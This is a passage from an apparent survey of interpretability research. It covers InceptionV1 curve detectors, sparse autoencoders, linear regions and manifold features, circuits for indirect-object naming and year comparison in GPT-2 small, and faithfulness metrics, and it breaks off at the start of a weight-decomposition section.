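Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in mixed3b that seem to detect curves, each at a different orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give seven arguments that the neurons really do this. Four concern what activates the neurons and three concern the weights:

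1. If researchers adjust an image until one of these neurons is as active as possible, the result is a curve.
2. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation.
3. Artificial drawings of curves activate it too, while straight lines and sharp corners have a much weaker effect.
4. As a photograph rotates, one neuron's activation fades and the next one's rises.
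5. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that take input from them detect shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. A set of weights written by hand, following the same method, gives similar activations.

Cammarata labelled more than 800 images for one of the ten curve detectors, neuron 379, without seeing its activations. Nearly all the strong activations came from curves. But strong activations are rare, and most images with curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted each image by its activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest mostly to noise and labelling errors, and in many of these images they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The evidence that the neuron detects curves is therefore stronger than the evidence that it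 detects only curves.

The drawings allowed finer control, and some raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less reliable than their smooth average response suggests.

### Reading the weights and rewriting them by hand

The curve detectors in mixed3b are built mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. The large positive weights lie along an arc, so the later neuron activates when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

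This reading is approximate. Olah and colleagues computed the grid by multiplying two weight matrices, leaving out the ReLU between them. They also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the account by setting the weights of artificial neurons by hand. These neurons approximated the activations of the learned ones on drawings of curves with a range of radii and orientations. According to Black and colleagues, replacing the original detectors in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones caused minimal loss of performance. This suggests that the many small, unexplained weights matter little for detecting curves. But a small loss could also mean that the classifier hardly needs these ten neurons, so interpreting the result requires comparing it with the loss from removing them.

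Some orientations did not strongly activate any of the ten neurons, although together the neurons were supposed to cover every orientation. Cammarata and colleagues partly attributed these gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. They also found that curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b had "echoes", or weak responses to curves rotated by 180°, which were absent in mixed3b.

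### The missing curve detectors

Superposition would produce double curve neurons, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the underlying features. She trained one on each of the first five layers, with up to eight times as many latents as neurons. In mixed3b, some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others detected curves at the missing orientations. The network therefore represented these orientations even though it had no single neuron for each.

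The SAE mostly split double curve neuron 359 into three latents, one for each of the two curves and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the last was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double curve latent was weaker and the two single curve latents were stronger. This fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a stronger penalty can also make a dictionary less faithful. In Olah's absolute-value model, a stronger penalty encouraged the transcoder to memorise a data point.

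Other neurons split in similar ways. One that responded to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur. Gorton believes these examples are typical but gives no systematic count. Her evidence comes from photographs, optimised images and drawings, so the new curve detectors do not yet have the kind of evidence from weights that supports the original ten.

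Gorton's main experiments also covered only part of mixed3b. The layer has several branches that process the image with different filter sizes, and she trained the SAE on the 5 × 5 branch, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. When she later trained an SAE on the whole layer, many features were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, though even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight on the 5 × 5 branch. The latents from the first experiment are still valid, but a dictionary trained on one branch can't capture all the features in the layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) follows up with more examples of features spread across the network and leaves a view of the whole network to future work.

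### An on/off code for each linear region

Two years before Gorton's study, Black and colleagues proposed linear regions as the basic units, because scaling an activation can switch later neurons on or off. They identified each region by a "spline code", which lists every neuron from a chosen layer onwards as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off.

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the first section has the codes 00, 10 and 11 as x increases. Neighbouring regions normally differ in one digit, because crossing a boundary switches one neuron on or off. Black and colleagues use the number of differing digits, called the Hamming distance, as a rough measure of how differently the network treats two activations.

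They tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. Their copy of InceptionV1 had a normalisation step that the original lacks, so it was a different trained network from the one the curve researchers had studied. Gorton checked her copy against the original and corrected the differences.

#### One meaning per region

The first prediction was that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. Black and colleagues clustered activations from a middle layer of InceptionV1 and various MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a kind of animal or DNA sequences. Clustering the spline codes instead of the activations also worked, even though the codes discard the size of every activation. One cluster contained decimal points in numbers, and another references to figures and tables.

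In an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that this shows only that similar inputs have similar activations, which is unsurprising. Stronger evidence would be a single polysemantic direction whose meaning changes from one stretch to the next.

Black and colleagues compared clusters with directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older way of writing data as sums of parts, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. If a strong version of their view were right, even these directions might change meaning as they crossed boundaries. But most of the directions had one meaning throughout, and the same was true in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues count the prediction as supported, but this part of the experiment supports directions at least as much as clusters.

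#### More boundaries between classes

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between their codes by the ordinary distance between their activations in InceptionV1. Without this division, the measure would be higher for images of different classes simply because their activations are further apart.

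The density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶). It was larger in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network. Along a path from one image's activation to another's in an earlier layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most, but this trend was weak.

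This is the best-supported of the three predictions, but it may not require treating regions as units. The slope changes at region boundaries, so the density of boundaries roughly measures how much the network's function bends. One critic compares the regions to the segments of a sine curve drawn as straight lines between random points. The length of each segment is mostly noise, but the average density of segments can show where a function bends most. Another reader suggests measuring the change in the derivative directly, which also works for networks with smooth activation functions.

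#### How far a direction keeps its meaning

The third prediction was that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues tested this in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed. They concluded that boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Even that is uncertain, because the same peak appeared when they started from random noise.

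The prediction could fail because the network's map within a region is affine, so it has a constant term. Scaling an activation by λ inside one region makes each logit a straight line in λ. If two logits are λ + 3 and 2λ + 1, the first is larger below λ = 2 and the second is larger above it. The predicted class changes at λ = 2 without any neuron switching on or off, so staying in one region does not guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning.

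### Are regions worth the trouble?

Black and colleagues argue that researchers can cluster the codes and study the clusters instead of each region, which answers the most obvious objection, that there are far too many regions.

But clustering puts a whole photograph into one group, even if it shows several things. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day should have one feature for the duck and another for the weather, so that each can be combined with other things. Black and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and compare a clustering to a sparse dictionary in which only one latent can be active at a time. They suggest learning a dictionary of the spline codes instead, so that several parts could be active together. In the discussion, one of them added that he expected these parts to interact, in which case adding them would not always work.

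Black and colleagues' measure of similarity, the Hamming distance between codes, is also unreliable. They expect regions with similar codes to have similar maps, provided that no neuron has unusually large weights. But in the three-region example, the regions with codes 00 and 11 both have slope 0, although their codes differ in both digits, and the region between them has slope 1. ARC's hand-built network has four regions with different codes and the same map. Black and colleagues suggest in a footnote comparing the matrices of the affine maps directly, by the size of their difference. This would solve the problem in both examples if it also included the constant terms, but the main experiments use Hamming distance.

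Normalisation in transformers rescales features by an amount that depends on everything in the residual stream, so a model could not easily use the exact size of one feature. A reader argued that this should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. The researchers agreed that this seemed reasonable, but replied that both can be meaningful, and that if every boundary passes through zero, the regions extend outwards forever and behave much like directions.

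The same reader questioned whether regions are needed at all. Every ReLU network has them, even an untrained one, and work on modular addition had explained nonlinear steps using meaningful directions before and after each step. The reply was that an explanation still has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere. Black and colleagues were not sure that the gains justified giving up directions that mean the same thing everywhere.

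### When a feature is a circle

Recent work still holds that single directions are not enough, but it has mostly studied the shapes that activations form, without tracking which neurons are on. These shapes can affect how an SAE's latents look. Suppose a layer represents an angle t as the point (cos t, sin t) on a circle, with all angles equally common. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. If only one latent may be active, twelve latents spaced 30° apart still recover about 98% of the variance. Each of the twelve then looks like a detector for one range of angles, although the layer has only one feature, the angle.

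*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape, like the four in the example. In shattering, separate latents cover separate pieces, like the twelve. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group covers the whole shape. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call the shapes manifolds, but admit that the name is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

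They trained SAEs on synthetic sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Compact capture worked best with about four active latents, while fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model in which days of the week, years, temperatures and colours form curved shapes. All the SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance but needed many more latents for each shape than it had dimensions, a sign of dilution. For years, some latents tracked the last digit and others the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where much of this team works, gives the example of temperature, with a latent for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

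The shapes also affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly. Increasing a single latent can instead push an activation off the curve, which may be why steering with single latents often works badly.

This complicates the requirement that rerunning a method should produce the same decomposition. Rotating all twelve directions in the circle example by 15° gives a different dictionary with exactly the same error. Bhalla and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from equally good ways of dividing up the same shape. A fairer test would compare what groups of latents cover together. Finding the right groups is difficult because latents that point in similar directions do not reliably belong together. The team instead grouped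 latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, but the team calls the method a workaround.

### The curve detectors as one feature

The same could be true of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single latents with blocks of several directions. Each block has a vector of coordinates z_g, and a simple version keeps the k blocks for which ‖z_g‖ is largest. The reconstruction is

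x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

where the rows of D_g are the block's directions. The sparsity limit counts active blocks, so an activation can move freely within a block at no extra cost. A circle needs one block with two directions. The coordinates can be negative, which a ReLU would prevent.

On synthetic sums of known shapes, the block methods recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The team built the data on the same assumption as the methods, so a good result was likely. In the vision model DINOv3, they gave each block 16 directions, but most features effectively used only two to four.

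When InceptionV1 was shown drawings of curves at different angles, each neuron and each SAE latent responded to a limited range of angles, while one block of the block-sparse featurizer covered the whole rotation. The companion post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, concludes that the neurons and the latents are fragments of one continuous feature.

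A loop alone would be weak evidence for this, because rotating a drawing 360 degrees produces a closed loop of activations in any continuous network, trained or not. The more informative finding is that a single block contained the loop, even though the method was not set up to look for curves. Moving activations around the loop and measuring the effect on later layers would test whether InceptionV1 uses the loop as one feature.

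The block also contained waves that repeat two or more times per turn. Fel and colleagues use the second of these to explain why some curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond equally to curves 180° apart. The same idea could explain the weaker echoes. For example, a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos t + 1.5 cos 2t)

outputs 2.5 at its preferred angle, 0.5 at the opposite angle and nothing halfway between. With 0.5 in place of 1.5, the echo disappears, as it does in mixed3b. Many of the neurons that add modulo 59 have a similar second wave at twice their main frequency.

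If this account is right, Gorton's missing detectors are real, but the number of curve detectors depends on the counting method. A wider dictionary could divide the same circle into more pieces. The original weight analysis could still be correct, since it explains how each neuron responds to its part of the circle.

### Regions of activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, return to regions, but define them by where activations gather. Their method fits a large set of overlapping clusters to a model's activations. An activation in cluster k is approximately

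x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where μ_k is the centre of the cluster and W_k holds ten directions in which its members vary. This adds some of the detail that ordinary clustering leaves out. Two activations in the same cluster can have different coordinates z, so the method can describe how they differ.

The method was trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with up to 32,000 clusters. Some clusters contained a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad topic such as films or emotions. Moving an activation towards a cluster's centre steered the model better than SAE latents did in most settings, often about twice as well. On five of eight tasks that tested locating a concept inside the model, the method beat a strong technique trained with labels.

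These clusters differ from the linear regions in the polytope study because their boundaries do not depend on which neurons are on. The duck on a sunny day is also partly a problem for them, because the method assumes that each activation comes from one cluster, even when it combines several independent features. In Fel and colleagues' synthetic test, where every activation was a sum of several shapes, the published version of the method broke up or flattened the shapes. A version modified to use block sparsity did much better. How much this matters for Llama or Gemma depends on whether their activations are also such sums. Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both treat that as a working hypothesis.

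## Two circuits in GPT-2 small, found by patching and checked with dictionaries

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. OpenAI trained it on ordinary web text rather than on specific tasks, but researchers can pick a narrow behaviour and generate thousands of prompts with known right answers. They have done this for naming the indirect object of a sentence, which depends mostly on attention heads, and for choosing a year later than a given one, which depends on the MLPs.

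In an indirect-object prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and was positive on 99.3% of them. The model's accuracy is lower because another word can have a higher logit than either name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a sparse-feature study of the model's mistakes on this task, measured an accuracy of 79.7%.

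### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. For each prompt they made a second one with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to", which has no right answer. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the last word with its output from the second prompt. They let the change reach the logits directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads, so that they measured only that head's own contribution.

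Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from 0) had a large positive effect, and Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's W_OV and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

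Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it could attend to. They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend mainly to the second "John". When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". One step earlier in the circuit, some heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Others attend to the word after the first "John". These are induction heads, which usually help a model continue a sequence it has seen before.

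Much of what these heads pass on is the position of the first "John", not the name. Patching the earlier heads with outputs that gave a wrong position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four heads in layers 7 and 8. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

So the circuit finds the repeated name, keeps the name movers from attending to it, and copies the other one. If this is right, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

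Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. Four of them already behaved much like name movers, but one normally copied the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that this backup comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The circuit has 26 heads, including the backup heads, but it leaves the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible.

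### What the 87% measures

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the unrelated-name prompts, taken separately for each template. This keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name it is. The circuit alone gave a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

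A high score doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy scores 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed similarly. The two did perform similarly after the removal of random sets of heads or whole groups, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire logit difference.

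The 87% also depends on how the test is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Much higher |
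| Replace activations with those from a single unrelated-name prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, not only where the circuit says a head is unused | Lower |
| Average over more unrelated-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

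Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is about connections at particular tokens, so ablating connections at those tokens tests it most directly. That test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The result in the last row of the table depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so Wang and colleagues' formula gives 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

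Miller and colleagues argue that no single kind of ablation is correct, because the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. It reads a string and outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the model needs. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

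Similarly, under zero ablation, the circuit in GPT-2 small would have to include whatever determines that a name comes next, while mean ablation preserves that information outside the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues use an even harder test on another language model, choosing ablations that do as much damage as possible.

This matters because researchers often check new methods against the indirect-object circuit. The circuit's fame causes a further problem when the method is an AI agent, because an agent that already knows the circuit can describe it without running experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit using head numbers from the literature and credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find a new circuit.

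### Dictionaries built from known attributes

Patching whole heads doesn't split a head's output into features. SAEs do, but usually nobody knows which features they should find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary for comparison from three attributes of each prompt: the indirect object (IO), the repeated subject (S), and which of the two names comes first. The vector for "IO is Mary", for example, is

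u(IO = Mary) = average activation when IO is Mary − average over all prompts

They calculated these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads, using 20,000 prompts. They reconstructed each activation as the overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes. For example, suppose a head's output averages (1, 1) overall, (3, 1) when IO is Mary and (0, 2) when IO is John. Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (2, 0) for Mary and (−1, 1) for John.

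They compared this supervised dictionary with SAEs trained either on indirect-object prompts or on ordinary web text, using three tests.

In the first test, approximation, they replaced the activations of a whole group of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one, which was about 3.3 on their prompts. They also did the reverse, deleting the reconstruction and keeping only the overall average and the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing useful, this should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their average. The supervised dictionary and the standard SAEs trained on indirect-object prompts did well in both directions, but SAEs trained on web text did not.

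The second test is control. To change the indirect object from Mary to John, the supervised edit adds u(IO = John) − u(IO = Mary), which is (−3, 1) in the example. Like subspace patching, this alters only part of the activation. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from a prompt where the indirect object is John. With an SAE, the edit had to remove one latent and add another. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but SAEs that keep only the three largest latents came close to matching it.

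An SAE could pass this test without separating the attributes. If it had one latent for every combination of two names and an order, about 100,000 in all, a single swap could replace the entire activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

The third test is whether a latent's label matches its causal role. Makelov and colleagues scored labels by precision (the share of a latent's active prompts that fit the label) and recall (the share of fitting prompts on which the latent is active). If a latent is active on 100 prompts, 80 of which have Mary as the indirect object, and there are 120 such prompts, its precision is 80% and its recall is 67%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.73. Many latents had labels with F1 scores above 0.8. Makelov and colleagues then repeated the edits but chose the latents by their labels. The best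 SAEs remained competitive, though they came closest to the supervised dictionary when latents were chosen without using labels.

### What the SAEs missed

The SAEs had particular trouble with the query of head 10.0, one of the name movers. This query contains both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. In a large set of SAEs with different sizes and sparsity penalties, the best had latents for 85% of the IO names, but none had them for more than 10% of the S names. The supervised vectors for IO are slightly longer than those for S. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the IO part of the activations, the SAEs found more S names. A somewhat larger feature in the same activation can therefore cause an SAE to miss a feature that affects the output.

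The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. This attribute has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more latents, active on small and mostly separate groups of prompts that had nothing obvious in common. SAEs trained from different random starting points split it more similarly than chance would explain, so randomness in training is not the whole reason. In a toy model with two clusters of random points, an SAE with enough latents had a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, so the training objective itself can favour the less natural description.

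The supervised dictionary also showed that the IO name plays a role in the name movers' attention that Wang and colleagues had not fully described. A head's attention to a token depends on the dot product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of four vectors, one for the average and one for each attribute, the product has 16 terms. For head 10.0, most of these were close to zero. One of the exceptions was the term that pairs IO in the query with IO in the key, which was negative. Head 10.0 therefore reduces its attention to both names and uses their order to tell them apart. The name movers in layer 9 don't do this, but their outputs supply the IO name that appears in head 10.0's query.

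The supervised dictionary isn't an independent check on the circuit, since Makelov and colleagues took the dictionary's attributes from the circuit. But a poor choice of attributes would have been noticeable, because the approximation was poor when they instead used the first, second and third names in the sentence as attributes.

### Choosing a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) scored the model by adding up the probabilities it assigned to two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits, then subtracting the total for the other two-digit numbers. The model's average score was 81.7%.

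To find the greater-than circuit, researchers patched in activations from prompts whose start year ended in 01. If a component carries the start year, patching it makes the model accept end years that are too early. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the logits of later years. Patching only the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits lowered performance by 56%, while patching its path through MLP 11 lowered it by 16%. MLP 8 affects the logits mostly through the later MLPs. The circuit shares heads 5.5 and 6.9 with the indirect-object circuit, where they are induction heads.

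Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving the "01" prompts to everything outside it. The model still scored 72.7%, or 89% of its original score. When they gave the "01" prompts only to the circuit instead, the score was −36.6%.

Makelov and colleagues used SAEs and found support for the role of the heads. They studied start years from 1701 to 1720 and seven heads, six of which are in this circuit. When they exchanged two latents in the heads' outputs, the model's prediction matched the one for a new start year 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

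Patching most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons individually had almost no effect. No single neuron can compare years, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of logits, whose cut-off is the same whether the start year is 1711 or 1790. Adding up the contributions of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of the right pattern, and including more neurons made the cut-off sharper.

In the two main dimensions of the MLPs' input, the start years lie in order along a curve. This ordering seems well suited to comparing years, but Hanna and colleagues couldn't show that the model needs it. Removing these dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. Even removing all information about the year that a linear method could read from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%.

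The circuit explains some of the model's mistakes. After "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the answer should be a lower number, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and still favours higher ones. It completes "17YY is smaller than 17" by repeating YY, but uses other heads and MLPs. The circuit is therefore used for more than one sentence, but it is not a general procedure for comparing numbers.

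### Following a year through the weights

Hanna and colleagues could see which neurons mattered on their prompts, but not which inputs would activate them on others. Dunefsky and colleagues used their transcoders to find this out from the weights. Within one token, a latent's contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed number. The year and the prediction are at different tokens, so here the contribution also passes through an attention head:

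a(t,s) · z_i · (e_j · W_OV d_i)

Here z_i is the activation of an early latent at the year token s, and d_i is that latent's output direction. The head's attention from the last token t to the year token is a(t,s), and e_j is the input direction of a latent in a later MLP. The attention and the activation depend on the prompt, but the part in brackets is the same for every prompt.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, let d_i = (2, 1), e_j = (−1, 2) and W_OV = ((1, 0), (1, 1)). The head turns (2, 1) into (2, 3), whose dot product with (−1, 2) is 4. If the early latent's activation is 1.5 and the head's attention is 0.5, the contribution is 0.5 × 1.5 × 4 = 3. If the attention falls to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.6, and for a year that doesn't activate the early latent it is zero, but the dot product is always 4. Another early latent with the output direction (1, −1) would have a fixed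 dot product of −1, so it would lower the later latent's input whenever the head passed it on. Patching the first latent on a single prompt would measure the contribution of 3, but not show how it splits into the three factors.

The formula doesn't explain the attention pattern, and it approximates normalisation as multiplication by a constant. It gives the contribution to the later latent's input, which affects the output only if the total input is large enough to activate that latent.

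Dunefsky and colleagues applied their method to a greater-than prompt and found latents in MLP 10, which received the year through head 9.1. They then looked at the latents in MLP 10 whose activations varied most with the start year. Early latents that respond to two-digit numbers had the strongest fixed connections to these latents through head 9.1. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because GPT-2 has only 100 two-digit tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and the researchers used no prompts beyond those needed to select the MLP 10 latents.

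The transcoder account also differs slightly from the patching account. Using patching, Hanna and colleagues connected head 9.1 to MLP 9 and directly to the logits, and found that MLP 10 relied mainly on earlier MLPs. The transcoder shows a direct connection from head 9.1 to MLP 10. Both results can be correct if this connection is weak or overlaps with what MLP 9 provides.

Dunefsky and colleagues also tested how much they could learn from the weights by trying to interpret latents without seeing the text that activated them. For one latent in layer 8, they found connections from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, surnames before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". When they looked at the text, they found that it activated most strongly on semicolons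 in citations.

Some latents are harder to read from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) applied a weight-based method to transcoders for GPT-2 small and two larger models, and found that most of the latents it could interpret responded to specific tokens. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had few such latents, even though its transcoder was very sparse.

### Fewer parts than neurons?

Dunefsky and colleagues next tested whether the transcoder's latents could explain MLP 10 more briefly than the MLP's neurons could. They ranked latents and neurons by how much their activations varied across 100 start years, kept the top k and set the rest to zero. When k was below 24, the latents performed better than the neurons, and a handful of latents recovered most of the original performance. Each of the most variable latents was active for a certain range of start years and raised the logits of the years after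 that range.

The 24th latent caused a sharp drop because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Removing it restored the performance, but the transcoder still didn't match the original model. The ranking may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, and a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer much. Setting the remaining parts to zero is only one possible ablation, and another could change the comparison.

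### Latents for a single start year

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives a third account of the same task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained one with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small. On average 79 latents were active at once, and the CLT's token accuracy was 59%. The study traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the latents that contributed most to the ten most likely answers, and measured their effect on every possible answer for about 100 start years.

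Some of the latents promote later years, but they don't look much like Hanna and colleagues' neurons. The latent with the largest contribution to the answer 18 promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year is 1790. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. A third contributes only when the start year is 11. A fourth even promotes low numbers after low start years.

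Other latents have no counterpart in the earlier accounts. One promotes even numbers after odd start years and is also active in ordinary text before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five, and a third promotes numbers ending in 2 after some start years ending in 1. Hanna and colleagues' score could not have detected such patterns, because moving some probability from 21 to 20 after a start year of 11, for example, does not change the total above 11.

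GPT-2 small may not use a lookup table, even though the narrow latents look like entries in one. The start years lie along a curve in the MLPs' input, and a sparse dictionary can split a continuous shape into pieces, as the circle example in the previous section shows. Goodfire also selected all its latents using a single prompt, and suggests that other start years would have revealed similar latents for other ranges.

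The location of the computation differs too. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 10 had the largest direct effect on the answer, and Dunefsky and colleagues' latents are also in layer 10. Goodfire gives the layer of only one of its nine example latents, but if it numbered them layer by layer, all nine are in layers 7 to 9. CLT latents in layer 8 can produce part of MLP 10's output, so the earlier location might reflect the same kind of shortcut that Lange and colleagues found in their XOR network. But Goodfire chose the nine for being clear or interesting, so they may not be typical.

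Only the patching study tested its complete circuit by running it inside GPT-2 small. The per-layer transcoders revealed connections that hold for every prompt, which patching could not do, and the CLT revealed numerical patterns nobody had thought to look for. Goodfire's evidence for these patterns is weaker because it consists of contributions and examples, without interventions on the latents. For several latents, the contributions don't match the examples. One latent, for instance, contributes only for start year 11 but is active before many small numbers in ordinary text. To find out whether GPT-2 small really gives higher probability to even years after odd ones, someone could suppress the corresponding latent's direction in the model and compare the probabilities of odd and even answers.

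## A 67-million-parameter language model split by its weights and by its activations

The accounts of GPT-2 small are hard to compare because they came from different teams that used different prompts and tests. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues trained one small language model, split its weights into simple parts, and trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on its activations. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads, and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They trained it on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code.

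Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) is the method used to split the model's weights. Its predecessors, APD and SPD, had mostly been applied to toy networks. VPD rests on the same disputed assumption as they do, that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms.

### Splitting the matrices

VPD splits 24 weight matrices, four from the attention and two from the MLP of each layer. It writes each one as

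W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

As in SPD, each term u vᵀ is a rank-one part that reads the input along v and writes along u. The number of parts can exceed the rank of the matrix. Δ is the remainder that makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.

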